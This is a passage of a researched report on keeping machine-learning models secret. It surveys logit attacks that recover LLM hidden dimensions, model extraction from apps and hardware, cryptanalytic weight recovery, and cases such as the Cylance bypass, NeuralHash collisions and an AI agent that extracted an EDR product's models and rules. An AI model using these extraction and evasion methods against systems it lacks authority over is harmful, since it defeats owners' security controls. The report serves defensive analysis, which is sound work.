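| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 |
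| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed all five results were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers also recovered the final matrix *W* of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, apart from an ambiguity that no number of queries can remove. They estimated that doing the same for the GPT-3.5 models would cost up to $8,000, but did not attempt it.

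Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and saw the singular values drop between indices 4,600 and 4,650. They took the true dimension to be 4,096, since designers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs would make the estimate too high. The guess is plausible, but babbage-002's dimension of 1,536 shows that OpenAI did not always choose a power of two.

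### How providers responded

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, making the attack impossible or more expensive. OpenAI had already stopped customers from requesting log-probabilities for the tokens of their own prompts, a feature that would have made the attack cheaper. One defence Carlini and colleagues suggested is to let customers use either the bias or the log-probabilities in a query, but not both. They calculated that this would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

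Withholding log-probabilities would not make the attack impossible. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can adjust the biases of other tokens until one just overtakes it, which reveals the difference between their scores. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough complete outputs this way would cost about $16,000 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, compared with $410 to $2,700 with log-probabilities. OpenAI appeared to be relying on this higher cost. But once somebody has paid it and published the results, anyone can use them to reconstruct further outputs from far fewer queries.

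Removing the bias option would stop every method Finlayson and colleagues knew of, but customers would lose a useful feature. A provider can also disguise the dimension by appending random numbers to the internal vector and matching columns to *W*, with values small enough not to affect the answers. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768 in this way.

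Hiding the dimension does not stop the scores from leaking other information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the 20 highest scores were enough to predict, better than chance, details of an input that the user had not asked about.

### What an attacker can do with the number

The hidden dimension gives a rough idea of a language model's size. Most known models with a dimension of 4,096 have about 7 billion weights, so Finlayson and colleagues thought that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. The total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. A competitor might learn something about the provider's costs from this estimate, but could not use it to build a better model.

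The dimension does not reveal the number of layers or any of the weights. Even the attack that recovers *W* cannot determine it completely, because for any invertible matrix *G*,

$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h),$$

so many different matrices fit the same outputs. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the final layer and no immediate practical harm from losing that layer. Recovering an entire network takes different methods, which have so far worked only on much simpler networks or with access to the hardware.

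The outputs that reveal the feature dimension are more useful than the dimension itself. The set of all combinations of *W*'s columns is different for every model, so it works as a signature. Customers can use it to notice when a provider has changed a model without telling them, and the developer of an open model can use it to check whether a company is selling the model in breach of its licence. Finlayson and colleagues think these benefits outweigh the harm to providers and see no need to change the interfaces.

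### Protecting templates when the attacker knows the design

Biometric standards do not rely on keeping the feature dimension or encoder secret. Under ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard on protecting biometric information, stored templates should be irreversible, so that nobody can rebuild the face from a template; unlinkable, so that nobody can tell whether templates in two databases belong to the same person; and renewable, so that the owner can cancel a leaked template and issue a new one for the same face.

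An ordinary feature vector meets none of the three criteria. Inverters can turn it back into a face, a simple comparison of vectors links a person's records across two databases that use the same encoder, and a new photograph of the same person gives nearly the same vector.

The office could help protect templates by using a secret random rotation as a key for each employee, storing only the rotated template, and rotating each new vector the same way before comparing them. This doesn't change the system's accuracy. Without the key, the stored template could belong to any face, and after a leak the office can draw a new rotation. One rotation for the whole company would be weaker, because the database would then look like the output of a single unknown encoder, which vec2vec can translate if it has enough vectors. Even with separate rotations, anyone who steals an employee's key along with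 the template can reverse the rotation and rebuild the face.

Whether the rotation scheme counts as irreversible therefore depends on what the attacker has. ISO/IEC 30136, the standard for testing template protection, defines several attackers. The weakest knows nothing about the scheme. Another has a large collection of faces and hopes one will match by chance. Stronger attackers know the whole algorithm, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, and under "full disclosure" they also have the keys. The scheme protects templates from an attacker who knows only the algorithm, but not from one who also has the keys.

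A scheme that passes even that test has to destroy some of the information in the template, which usually makes recognition less accurate. In 2017, Mai and colleagues considered the best available schemes far from practical for this reason.

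## Can an architecture stay secret once the model is in use?

An owner can keep most of an architecture secret by publishing nothing about it and running the model only on their own servers, though an attacker may still be able to infer the architecture's family from the model's answers. Once customers have a copy of the model, such as in a phone app or a door camera, an attacker can often recover the whole architecture.

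The easiest way to learn a model's architecture is to read about it. Companies describe their models in research papers, manuals and conference talks, and developers of open models publish the complete design. A product built on an open model has largely the same architecture, so the main thing its owner can keep secret is which model it uses. Some vision-language models, for example, reuse CLIP's image encoder. App developers often buy their models from a specialist supplier, and the software libraries inside the app can reveal which one.

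### Models inside apps

In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues searched 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores for machine learning models. They found 1,468 that ran a model on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored the model without encryption, so anyone could get it by downloading and unpacking the app.

The files contain the architecture as well as the weights, often in readable form. In the most common format, a file typically begins with the model's name, such as "VGG_CNN_S", and its layers have labels such as "conv1" and "relu". Some developers remove or scramble these labels. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes such obfuscation as the usual way to protect a model's structure. But Sun and colleagues point out that it doesn't stop an attacker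 from running the model, and someone with a working copy can send it any number of queries without the owner noticing.

Encryption protects the model file only until the app runs. The phone then has to decrypt the model, and the phone's owner can read its memory. Sun and colleagues tried to recover models this way from 82 apps, using standard tools on their own phones. Many apps did not start the model without something like a local bank account. The model did start in 29 apps, and the researchers recovered it from 18 of them (62%, although the paper prints 66%).

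The apps were not a random sample, since the researchers favoured popular models. However, they deliberately kept their tool simple, and a more skilled attacker might have recovered some of the 11 models it missed. Many apps also use the same purchased models, so the 18 models the tool recovered affected 347 apps.

Some developers had taken extra precautions. One encrypted the code that ran the model, and another encrypted its models twice. The maker of a malware detector left the model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand program features it took as input, expecting that nobody could use the model without the list. That list would also be valuable to someone writing malware. Sun and colleagues got past all three, because each app had to undo its own encryption to run the model.

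The apps' most sensitive models, which recognised faces or checked that a face belonged to a live person, ran on the phone, where attackers could reach them most easily. One such check was in 81 apps, so a leak from any of them would have helped an attacker against all the others. Some apps used remote models for tasks such as speech recognition, but the researchers found none that used them for security-critical tasks.

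Later tools recover more. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a tool called DeMistify automatically extracted models from apps and ran 82.73% of them. Developers can compile a model into machine code, which hides its layers from a casual reader, but several research groups have worked on reversing this step too.

Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, examined 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and found unencrypted weights in 368 of them. Some of the evidence is weak, as the number of unencrypted blocks of weights found in compiled models fell from 281 to 238 under a stricter test.

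Apple ships most of these models in a compiled format for which no public decompiler exists. The researchers wrote software that turned 155 of them back into models that ordinary tools can load. They found that all 22 models stored in an older format on the iPad were identical to those on the iPhone, so a copy from one device reveals the design used on both. When they reported that some files contained labels from an internal Apple database, Apple replied that this did not cross a security boundary.

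Similarly, if the camera unit at the office door contains the model and the manufacturer sells the same unit to anyone, an intruder can buy one and examine it at home. That unit would contain the architecture and the weights, but not the company's templates.

### Recognising a model by its answers

An attacker who can't get a copy of a model can still send it queries. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) shows that a classifier, called a "metamodel", can be trained to infer details of a network from its answers.

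They first trained 10,000 small networks to read handwritten digits, which took 40 days on one graphics card. The networks differed in 12 attributes. Eight concerned the architecture, such as the number of layers, the filter size, and whether the network used max pooling, which shrinks a picture by keeping only the largest of several neighbouring values. The other four concerned training, such as which part of the data the network was trained on.

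The researchers discarded inaccurate networks and combined some of the others into ensembles. They then sent the same 100 digit images to each of 5,000 networks and trained the metamodel to predict all 12 attributes from the outputs. The table shows its average accuracy on 1,000 networks not used in its training. The last two rows give results for images the researchers designed to reveal the attributes.

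| Images sent | Answer the attacker sees | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | – | 34.9% |
| 100 ordinary | Most likely digit | 39.5% |
| 100 ordinary | Least likely digit | 54.4% |
| 100 ordinary | Ranking of all ten digits | 69.7% |
| 100 ordinary | Probabilities | 73.4% |
| One designed image per attribute | Most likely digit | 52.7% |
| 100 designed | Scores | 80.1% |

There are 18,144 possible combinations of attributes, or about 14 bits, and the metamodel can predict each attribute separately. Some attributes are much easier to predict than others. From the probabilities for ordinary images, the metamodel could tell whether a network used max pooling 94.9% of the time, but it could tell whether the target was a single network or an ensemble only 54.0% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on either question.

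The top label for an ordinary image reveals little about a network's architecture because accurate networks nearly all give the same one. The least likely digit varies more, since training doesn't determine whether 6 or 8 is the less likely label for a 7. An attacker can also design an image that makes networks disagree on the top label. In one experiment, the pixels of a single image were adjusted until networks with max pooling tended to label it "1" and networks without it tended to label it "0". A new network's label for this image then correctly indicated whether it used max pooling 94.8% of the time. Returning only labels is therefore a weak defence against an attacker who can send any image, although an owner might notice images that don't look like digits.

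A metamodel can't identify a value missing from its training data, but it can still be useful when the target is somewhat unfamiliar. When Oh and colleagues trained one on networks with two or three layers of each kind and tested it on networks with four, it kept 77% to 81% of its advantage over guessing for the remaining attributes.

Training thousands of ImageNet networks would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used 19 public ones from five families: SqueezeNet, VGG, VGG with batch normalisation, ResNet and DenseNet. Given an unseen network's output probabilities for 100 ordinary photographs, the metamodel identified its family correctly 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. With 1,000 photographs, accuracy rose to 94.8%.

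Knowing the family helped the attacks only slightly. Adversarial examples made on one network from each family produced a wrong label 82.2% of the time. When the attacker first predicted the family and then used only surrogates from that family, the rate rose to 85.7%, close to the 86.2% for an attacker who knew the family. The networks mislabelled around 30% of the unaltered photographs, so these rates include mistakes they would have made without an attack.

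The gain was also uneven. Using only surrogates from the right family raised the error rate by 12 points for ResNet and 10 for DenseNet, but lowered it by 6 for SqueezeNet. With 100 photographs per test, the drop for SqueezeNet could be due to chance. The other families may also have been better surrogates for SqueezeNet than the only other model in its own family.

Researchers call this kind of recognition fingerprinting, though Lederer and colleagues use the same word for hidden marks that show which customer leaked a copy of a model. Language models have fingerprints too, such as the signature in their scores that Finlayson and colleagues described. LLMmap, a tool presented in 2025, sends a few chosen prompts and identifies the model from the wording of its replies, so it works even when a service returns no scores. If the model is open, the attacker can then look up its architecture by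 name.

### What memory traffic reveals

Recognising a model by its answers works best when the attacker already has similar models to compare it with. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* that different networks may answer most queries alike, and that this approach is almost useless against a design nobody has released, so they used the hardware to identify the architecture instead.

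The attacker has bought one device that contains the model, such as the computer of a self-driving car. The device's graphics processor does the calculations and keeps most of the data in separate memory chips. The attacker taps the connection between the processor and these chips and records the time and address of every read and write. Encrypting the data doesn't prevent the attack, because it uses only the addresses.

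A network runs its layers in order. Each layer reads its weights and the results of earlier layers, then writes its own. The attacker first works out each layer's type from how long it takes and how much data it reads and writes. For example, a ReLU layer replaces negative numbers with zero, so its output is the same size as its input, while a pooling layer's output is smaller.

Many layers look alike by these measures, and classifying each step of the computation separately gave the wrong layer type about 30% of the time. Hu and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from speech recognition that uses the surrounding words to identify an unclear one. For instance, designers rarely place two layers side by side if both only multiply and add, so a convolution is more likely to be followed by normalisation or a ReLU.

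The addresses then show how the layers connect. The weights never change while the network runs, so if one layer reads a location that another wrote to, it must be using that layer's results. Finally, the amount of data gives the size of each layer. If a filter *K* pixels wide moves across an input of width *W* in steps of *S* pixels, and the network adds *P* zeros at each edge, the output has width

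$$\left\lfloor \frac{W+2P-K}{S} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

An input width of 224 and an output width of 112 fit both a 7-pixel filter with padding *P* = 3 and stride *S* = 2 and a 3-pixel filter with *P* = 1 and *S* = 2. The attacker may therefore have several possible designs with the same sequence of layers.

Correcting the recovered sequence of layers would require adding, removing or replacing 2% to 7% of the layers for VGG and ResNet networks, and 13% for the more complicated NASNet. The recovered sequence for ResNet-18 lacked one normalisation layer and had one extra ReLU, but neither mistake affected the sizes.

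The researchers then used ensembles of four surrogates to try to make a ResNet-18 give a particular wrong label. When the surrogates came from other families, 14.6% to 25.5% of the attacks succeeded. The rate rose to 43% with larger ResNets as surrogates and to 75.9% with networks built from the extracted architecture. The architecture mattered much more here than in the experiment by Oh and colleagues, where any wrong label counted. FACESEC found a similar difference between impersonating a particular person and avoiding recognition.

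In this experiment, Hu and colleagues got their measurements from a profiling tool made by Nvidia, the graphics processor's manufacturer, rather than by tapping a connection. A real probe would probably record noisier data. When they added random errors of 30% to the measured volumes, the share of layers identified wrongly in a set of test networks rose from 8% to 16%, so the method can tolerate a fair amount of noise.

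Other hardware attacks need different kinds of access. Cache Telepathy (2018) requires a program that shares a processor's cache with the model, as can happen when two cloud customers use the same machine. The program counts the model's calls to certain matrix multiplication routines, which reveals the size of the matrices. CSI NN (2019) and TPUXtract (2024) use a probe that picks up electromagnetic emissions, so the attacker must be next to the device. CSI NN targets microcontrollers, and TPUXtract targets Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running neural networks on small devices. None of these attacks works for someone who can only reach the model over the internet.

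### Calculating the exact weights

Some cryptographers have gone further and recovered a network's weights from its outputs, much as they would recover a cipher's key. Most of their attacks apply to networks with ReLU layers. The output of such a network changes linearly with its input, except where a neuron's input crosses zero. There the neuron switches on or off, and the slope of the output changes abruptly.

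Take a single neuron that contributes $a\max(0, w\cdot x+b)$ to the output. At a point *x* where it switches, a small change δ in both directions gives

$$f(x+\delta)+f(x-\delta)-2f(x)=a\,|w\cdot\delta|.$$

The contributions of all the other neurons cancel out, as long as none of them switches nearby. Suppose that *a* is 1 and *w* is (2, −1). A change of 0.1 in the first input gives 0.2, and the same change in the second gives 0.1, so the first weight is twice as large in magnitude. Changing both inputs together gives 0.1 instead of 0.3, so the weights have opposite signs. The measurements would be the same for (−2, 1), so the attacker has to work out the correct sign another way. They then repeat the process for the next layer.

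In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this approach on networks with up to about 100,000 weights, but the time needed to find the signs grew exponentially with the number of neurons. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues eliminated this exponential growth and attacked a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.25 million weights. Both attacks require the model's full numerical scores at 64-bit precision.

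Attacks are harder when the model returns only a label, because most changes in slope don't affect the label. The first such attack, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), took several hours for a network with 100,000 weights. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues note that the networks in that study had at most four neurons, so nearly all the weights must have belonged to connections from the input. Their method follows the boundary between two labels until it bends, which shows that some neuron has switched. They reported recovering all 935,370 parameters of a network with 832 neurons that classified CIFAR-10 pictures. The best earlier label-only method would have needed about $2^{256}$ steps for this network.

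Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that for networks trained on real data, Carlini and colleagues read the network's internal values when testing the step that finds the signs, which a black-box attacker could not do. The attack can also get stuck. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single neuron that is almost always on can block it, since the attacker rarely sees the neuron switch, and that such switches become exponentially harder to find in deeper layers. It also gives a workaround, inferring the missing weights from the next layer.

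Ito and colleagues combined this technique with a new way to find the signs, and recovered trained networks using only labels. The networks were tiny, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The recovered copies gave the same labels as the originals for 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs, which were random noise rather than real pictures.

The smaller networks have 13,546 parameters each, and recovering one took about 5.3 billion queries. At $0.001 per query this would cost $5.3 million, and at ten queries a second it would take almost 17 years. The larger ones took about 106 billion queries. An attacker could train a network of this size in a few minutes, so at this price exact recovery makes no commercial sense.

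Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker can send inputs of any size and precision. An image service that accepts only 256 brightness levels would not let an attacker get close enough to a boundary to measure it this way.

The other usual assumption is that the attacker already knows the architecture. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can extract the weights of convolutional networks without this knowledge, so hiding the architecture is not enough to protect them. They report that other researchers had already shown the same for simpler networks in which every neuron connects to the whole previous layer.

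A neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the picture, so its weights outside the patch are zero. Once the attacker has calculated the weights of a few neurons, the width of the patch gives the filter size, and the smallest distance between two patches gives the stride, or how far the filter moves at each step. The number of different weight patterns gives the number of filters. A patch cut off at the edge shows that the network adds zeros there. Max pooling produces another kind of change in slope, at points where two neighbouring patches tie for the largest value, and the distance between those patches shows how many values each pooling window covers.

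Liu and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested, whether they used scores or labels. For one network with two convolutional layers, the whole attack took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes of computation when the attacker could see the scores. Finding the architecture required about 214,000 of those queries, but the attacker needed them anyway to find the weights, so keeping the architecture secret added hardly any work to the attack.

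These networks are also small, and nobody has yet used such methods on a network like ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights. But the field is moving quickly. In August 2026, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* still described label-only attacks on convolutional networks with max pooling as an open problem, and Liu and colleagues carried out such an attack in September.

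### What better protection costs

Returning less information is the easiest defence against queries. Returning only the top label made Oh and colleagues' metamodel almost useless with ordinary images, though not with designed ones. It also makes exact recovery of the weights far harder. Rounding the scores to a few decimals should similarly hinder attacks that need 64-bit precision, and most customers wouldn't miss the extra digits. But customers who rank results or set their own thresholds need scores of some kind.

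On phones, a model's owner can run it in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that other programs can't read. This would prevent the simple memory searches that worked for Sun and colleagues. But 54% of the apps in their study sped up the model with the phone's graphics processor, which a program in the protected area could not use easily or efficiently.

Owners can also protect only some layers and run the rest normally, which is faster but leaves part of the model exposed. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for models on phones, concludes that existing defences are still partial and reduce performance or make apps harder to deploy.

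Hiding memory traffic adds more overhead. Oblivious RAM disguises memory addresses so that an observer can't tell whether two operations use the same location. According to Hu and colleagues, it can require up to ten times the memory bandwidth, which makes it impractical for graphics processors. Adding random reads and writes has less overhead, but their test with noisy measurements suggests that it would not help much. They think it would be more useful to create false connections by having layers read results they don't need. An owner can also change how the software divides a network into steps, with little loss of speed, though an attacker who obtains the same software could learn the new pattern.

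If the owner runs the model on its own servers, outsiders have no access to the file or the hardware and can only send the model queries. The owner then has to pay for the computation, and users have to send their photographs to the company. The delay also matters for some products, and an office door that relies on a remote server can't recognise anyone when the connection fails.

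## What happened to products that relied on a hidden model?

Between 2019 and 2021, outsiders worked out or copied the hidden models behind three well-known products. Cylance and Apple had shipped their models to customers' devices in disguised form. Proofpoint had not released its model, but its product leaked the model's scores.

### Cylance's malware classifier

Cylance sold antivirus software that used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. The model came with the product in an encrypted file, and the company had obfuscated the code around it. In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which reported a simple change that made most malicious programs pass as harmless.

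The researchers learned the outline of the engine from patents and public talks, and the product's detailed log showed them a score between −1,000 and 1,000 for every file. The code was obfuscated but still orderly enough to follow, and it contained the key to the encrypted model. The researchers could also run the scoring software by itself with the model still encrypted, so they could test as many files as they liked without Cylance noticing.

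The model represented each file as 7,000 numbers. Most of these would have been hard to change without breaking the program, but some depended only on the text in the file. The model put far too much weight on text found in certain legitimate software as evidence that a file was safe, so a malicious program that also contained this text looked harmless. The researchers found this bias with the help of a second hidden mechanism, a short list of program families for which the product could overrule the model. They suspected that Cylance had added the list to correct the model's mistakes.

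In Skylight's largest test, 88.54% of 384 malicious files passed as harmless. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that Cylance's own tests gave a rate of 50%, and concludes that an attacker would need little effort either way. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes Skylight's chief executive as saying that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post together took about a week.

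Skylight did not warn Cylance before publishing, because it didn't regard the problem as an ordinary software vulnerability. Three days later, Cylance denied that the bypass was universal and said manipulating one type of feature could mislead the model "in limited circumstances". Cylance had added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In September, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance said it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight could not verify this.

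The main fault was in the model. Hiding it delayed the researchers by at most a week, and they found a bias that Cylance had either missed or not fully corrected. The CERT Coordination Center did not expect an easy solution, because neural networks in other fields have similar weaknesses and the remaining features almost certainly still allowed attackers to evade detection. It advised developers to keep using other detection methods alongside machine learning.

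### Proofpoint's email filter

Proofpoint's filter gives each email several scores that help decide whether it is spam. In September 2019, researchers from Silent Break Security presented a copy of part of this filter, which they had made without access to the original model. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE still updates, describes how they did it.

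The filter wrote its scores into each email's header, the technical information that mail programs normally hide. The researchers sent many emails through the system, collected the scores, and trained a small neural network to predict them from the words in each email. This copy showed which words raised or lowered the score, and they used it to write emails that the real filter scored more favourably. MITRE's account doesn't mention the researchers knowing the real model's architecture. It also doesn't include a success rate or how long the copying took.

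The leak was added to the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-20634 in March 2020. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020), whose title swaps two digits of the number, rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said the copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam. Most customers also had a newer engine, which updated its model in real time for each recipient. Customers could switch off the header without losing protection, or stop the system from returning it to strangers in bounce messages.

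MITRE says the researchers bypassed the live system, while Proofpoint says a bypass would work only if a customer relied on the older engine alone. Both could be right, since customers set up the product differently.

Proofpoint's architecture stayed secret, but the scores its product revealed were enough to train a surrogate. Its frequent updates are a better defence than Cylance's encryption, because a copy of a changing model gradually goes out of date. An old copy may still remain useful for some time, though, because an updated filter has to treat most emails as it did before.

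### Apple's NeuralHash

In early August 2021, Apple announced that it would check photographs being uploaded to its iCloud storage service against known images of child sexual abuse. A neural network on the phone, NeuralHash, would turn each photograph into a short code for comparison with the codes of known images. The code had to stay the same when someone resized or compressed the photograph.

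Apple's NeuralHash model had been on people's phones, under misleading names, since iOS 14.3 was released in December 2020. iClarified's *Apple's CSAM Photo Scanner Reverse Engineered, Algorithm Exists in iOS 14.3* (2021) quotes the developer who found it, known as Asuhariet Ygvar, as saying that it was a MobileNetV3, a published architecture designed for phones. Ygvar posted a working reconstruction on 17 or 18 August. Tsai (2021), in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision*, cites a report by the news site Motherboard that someone claimed a collision, meaning two different images with the same code, hours later. OSNews credits a user named Cory Cornelius with producing one. The model had gone unnoticed for eight months, but it was exposed about two weeks after Apple announced its purpose.

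The collision came so quickly because NeuralHash, unlike a password hash, has to ignore small changes to its input. Anyone with a copy can therefore follow the network's gradient to bring one picture's code closer to another's. In *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, Schneier (2021) expected people to next create harmless pictures that the system classified as prohibited.

Apple told Motherboard that the extracted model was not the final version. This was not very reassuring, because the final version would also have been on customers' phones and would have had to ignore the same small changes to pictures. The rest of Apple's system was a better defence because it did not depend on keeping NeuralHash secret. Apple planned to examine an account only after about 30 matches, check those matches with a second model on its own servers, and have a person review them before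 reporting anyone. An attacker could not easily have tested pictures against the second model.

These safeguards would have made it much harder to get an innocent person reported, but nobody could test them in practice. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Critics mainly objected that governments could make Apple search for other kinds of images, an objection that would have applied even if nobody had found the model. Schneier thought Apple had considered the cryptography but not how people might attack the system as a whole.

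### AI agents as reverse engineers

Companies still ship hidden models. MITRE reports that in March 2025, researchers at the security company Skyld recovered several from the Google Photos app for Android. Some were unencrypted, and the researchers captured the encrypted ones after the app had decrypted them for use. Surveys of phone apps had found the same weakness years earlier. MITRE lists the case as an exercise and does not report that anyone misused the models.

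The closest recent parallel to Cylance is Cortex XDR, a Palo Alto Networks security product that monitors company computers for malware and suspicious behaviour. *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (Chester, 2026) describes giving the product's files to an AI agent running on OpenAI models for cybersecurity work, with access to a reverse-engineering tool. The agent extracted seven machine learning models and wrote software to run them separately from the product. One of them assesses Windows programs using 22,977 features and combines the results of many decision trees.

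The agent also decrypted thousands of hand-written detection rules, using fixed keys it found in the product. Chester checked some of the agent's findings by triggering the alerts that the extracted rules predicted. One rule exempted a particular command, and when Chester used that exemption, the product allowed an action it normally blocked. This bypass relied on a flaw in a rule rather than in a model. The post does not report how much malware could get past the seven models.

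Chester works for SpecterOps, a company that tests its customers' defences, and says the company has extracted the rules and models of every major product of this kind. The post also refers to similar work at another security company, TrustedSec. The post is good evidence that AI agents can now do this work, but weak evidence of how much they save, because Chester gives no costs or working hours and doesn't compare the agent with a human expert. Skylight's researchers took only a week in 2019, so the work was not very expensive even then.

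AI agents probably make more difference after the first extraction. A company can encrypt its model with a new key or rearrange its code in every release, which used to create tedious extra work for a human analyst. An agent can repeat the analysis overnight, and an attacker can run several agents on different products. These changes therefore probably delay attackers less than they used to.

Chester still considers these products necessary, partly because they also send data to the vendor's servers for analysis. The agent had only the local files, so it could not extract what ran on those servers.

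### How often attackers need to know the model

The July 2026 version of MITRE's catalogue contains 68 case studies. Fifty are exercises, in which researchers attacked a system to test or demonstrate something, and 18 are incidents. None of the incident summaries describes an attacker using the architecture or weights of a hidden model. Many of these attackers stole passwords or spread malicious software packages, and a model's design hardly matters for such attacks.

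Four of the incidents involved getting past a recognition model, or selling a tool to do so:

- Two people used videos made from stolen photographs to pass a face check at a Shanghai tax office, and collected $77 million through false invoices.
- A man wore the same wig in his selfies as in the photographs on his forged driving licences. The identity service ID.me accepted some of them, and he received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits from California.
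- A criminal group sold software that generated fake identity documents and videos for opening accounts at financial companies.
- Phishing websites altered companies' logos and got past an image model that looked for imitations, but other parts of the same detector caught them.

The attackers in these cases knew what the systems were checking for, and no owner could have hidden that. This suggests that the company with the office door should worry about someone holding a photograph or video up to the camera before it worries about someone discovering the network's layers.

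Researchers use inside knowledge more often, though still not in most cases. MITRE labels three of the first 32 case studies in the catalogue as involving full access to a model. In a fourth, Microsoft's own testers broke into an internal service and took the model file. Cylance is a fifth, although MITRE records only that Skylight had access to the product. These five are about 16% of the total, and the labels may miss others. In two of the five, the researchers didn't need to take a product apart. One team set up a fake company page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and employees of the real company uploaded private models to it. Another team found more than a thousand models in online storage that the owners had left unsecured.

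Attackers could often defeat a hidden model with only partial knowledge of it. Researchers at Kaspersky attacked one of the company's own malware detectors, whose model ran on Kaspersky's servers. Software on the user's computer measured each file's features before sending them to the model, so the researchers could identify the features by examining that software. They trained surrogate models with various architectures, and most of the malicious files they altered to fool a surrogate also got past the real detector. The list of features was therefore more important to keep secret than the architecture.

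Researchers learned from published papers which architectures and training data commercial translation services used. They then trained a copy on the services' translations and used it to cause errors in Google Translate and Systran. MITRE testers fooled a commercial face identification service with a printed pattern they had designed using a surrogate model trained on public data.

Some attackers want a model's abilities and don't need its design. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts to send its model Claude about 16 million queries, and had trained their own models on the answers. Keeping Claude's architecture and weights on Anthropic's servers did not prevent this.

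### What the published cases leave out

MITRE relies on contributors to submit its case studies, so they are not a random sample of attacks. Trend Micro, a security company that contributed one, reported that MITRE had accepted only 31 since 2020. Security companies can win customers by publishing a successful attack but have little reason to publish a failed one, so secrets that hold usually go unreported. Three famous failures therefore don't show whether hidden models fail rarely or almost always.

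Successful attacks also go unreported. Criminals who have extracted a model benefit from keeping quiet, and the owner may never find out. Chester says professional testers, too, keep their methods of getting past security products to themselves. Stolen architectures may therefore be absent from MITRE's 18 incidents because attackers rarely need them, or because nobody noticed when they were used. The first explanation seems more likely for the frauds with wigs and videos, because investigators learned the attackers' methods, which required no knowledge of the model.

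Studies that choose their targets before knowing the outcome are better evidence of how often secrecy works. The surveys of models inside apps did this, as did the test that inferred the input sizes of four cloud vision services. Chester's statement that every major product was defeated is close to this kind of evidence, but the details are public for only one product. All three suggest that a determined analyst usually succeeds against a model or preprocessing step within reach. They provide little evidence about architectures that never leave a company's servers.

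A published failure also doesn't by itself show that hiding the model was a mistake, because public models fail too. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial*, studied how attacks on one model could weaken or bypass Gmail's whole malware detection system. Google had already published that model, which identifies file types.

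Skylight's chief executive told SearchSecurity that the researchers had also tried to get software from CrowdStrike, a competitor of Cylance, but it was harder to obtain. They chose Cylance partly because its product was easy to download. Restricting access to the product protected CrowdStrike from this team, but it would not have stopped an attacker willing to become a customer or break into a customer's network.

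## Do secret keys and random choices protect better than a secret design?

A random key can hold far more bits than a hidden architecture, and an owner can give every copy of a model a different key. In published tests, keyed classifiers resisted most attackers who had to guess the key. But the simplest ones failed almost completely against attackers who could send queries or had the network's weights, because those attackers didn't need the key. Making new random choices for each picture helped little on its own but more when combined with keys.

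### Giving a classifier a key

In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) proposed publishing a classifier's whole design and hiding only a key. The key controls how the system transforms each picture before passing it to the network, in both training and use. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, the training data and the kind of transformation, and can see the system's outputs but not the key or the transformed pictures. They also proposed giving every classifier its own key, so that each self-driving car, for example, would have a slightly different network.

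Researchers tested a very simple transformation, which shuffles all of an image's pixels into an order set by the key. A handwritten digit of 28×28 pixels has 784! possible orders, so specifying one takes about 6,400 bits. A network can still learn from the shuffled images because they all use the same order.

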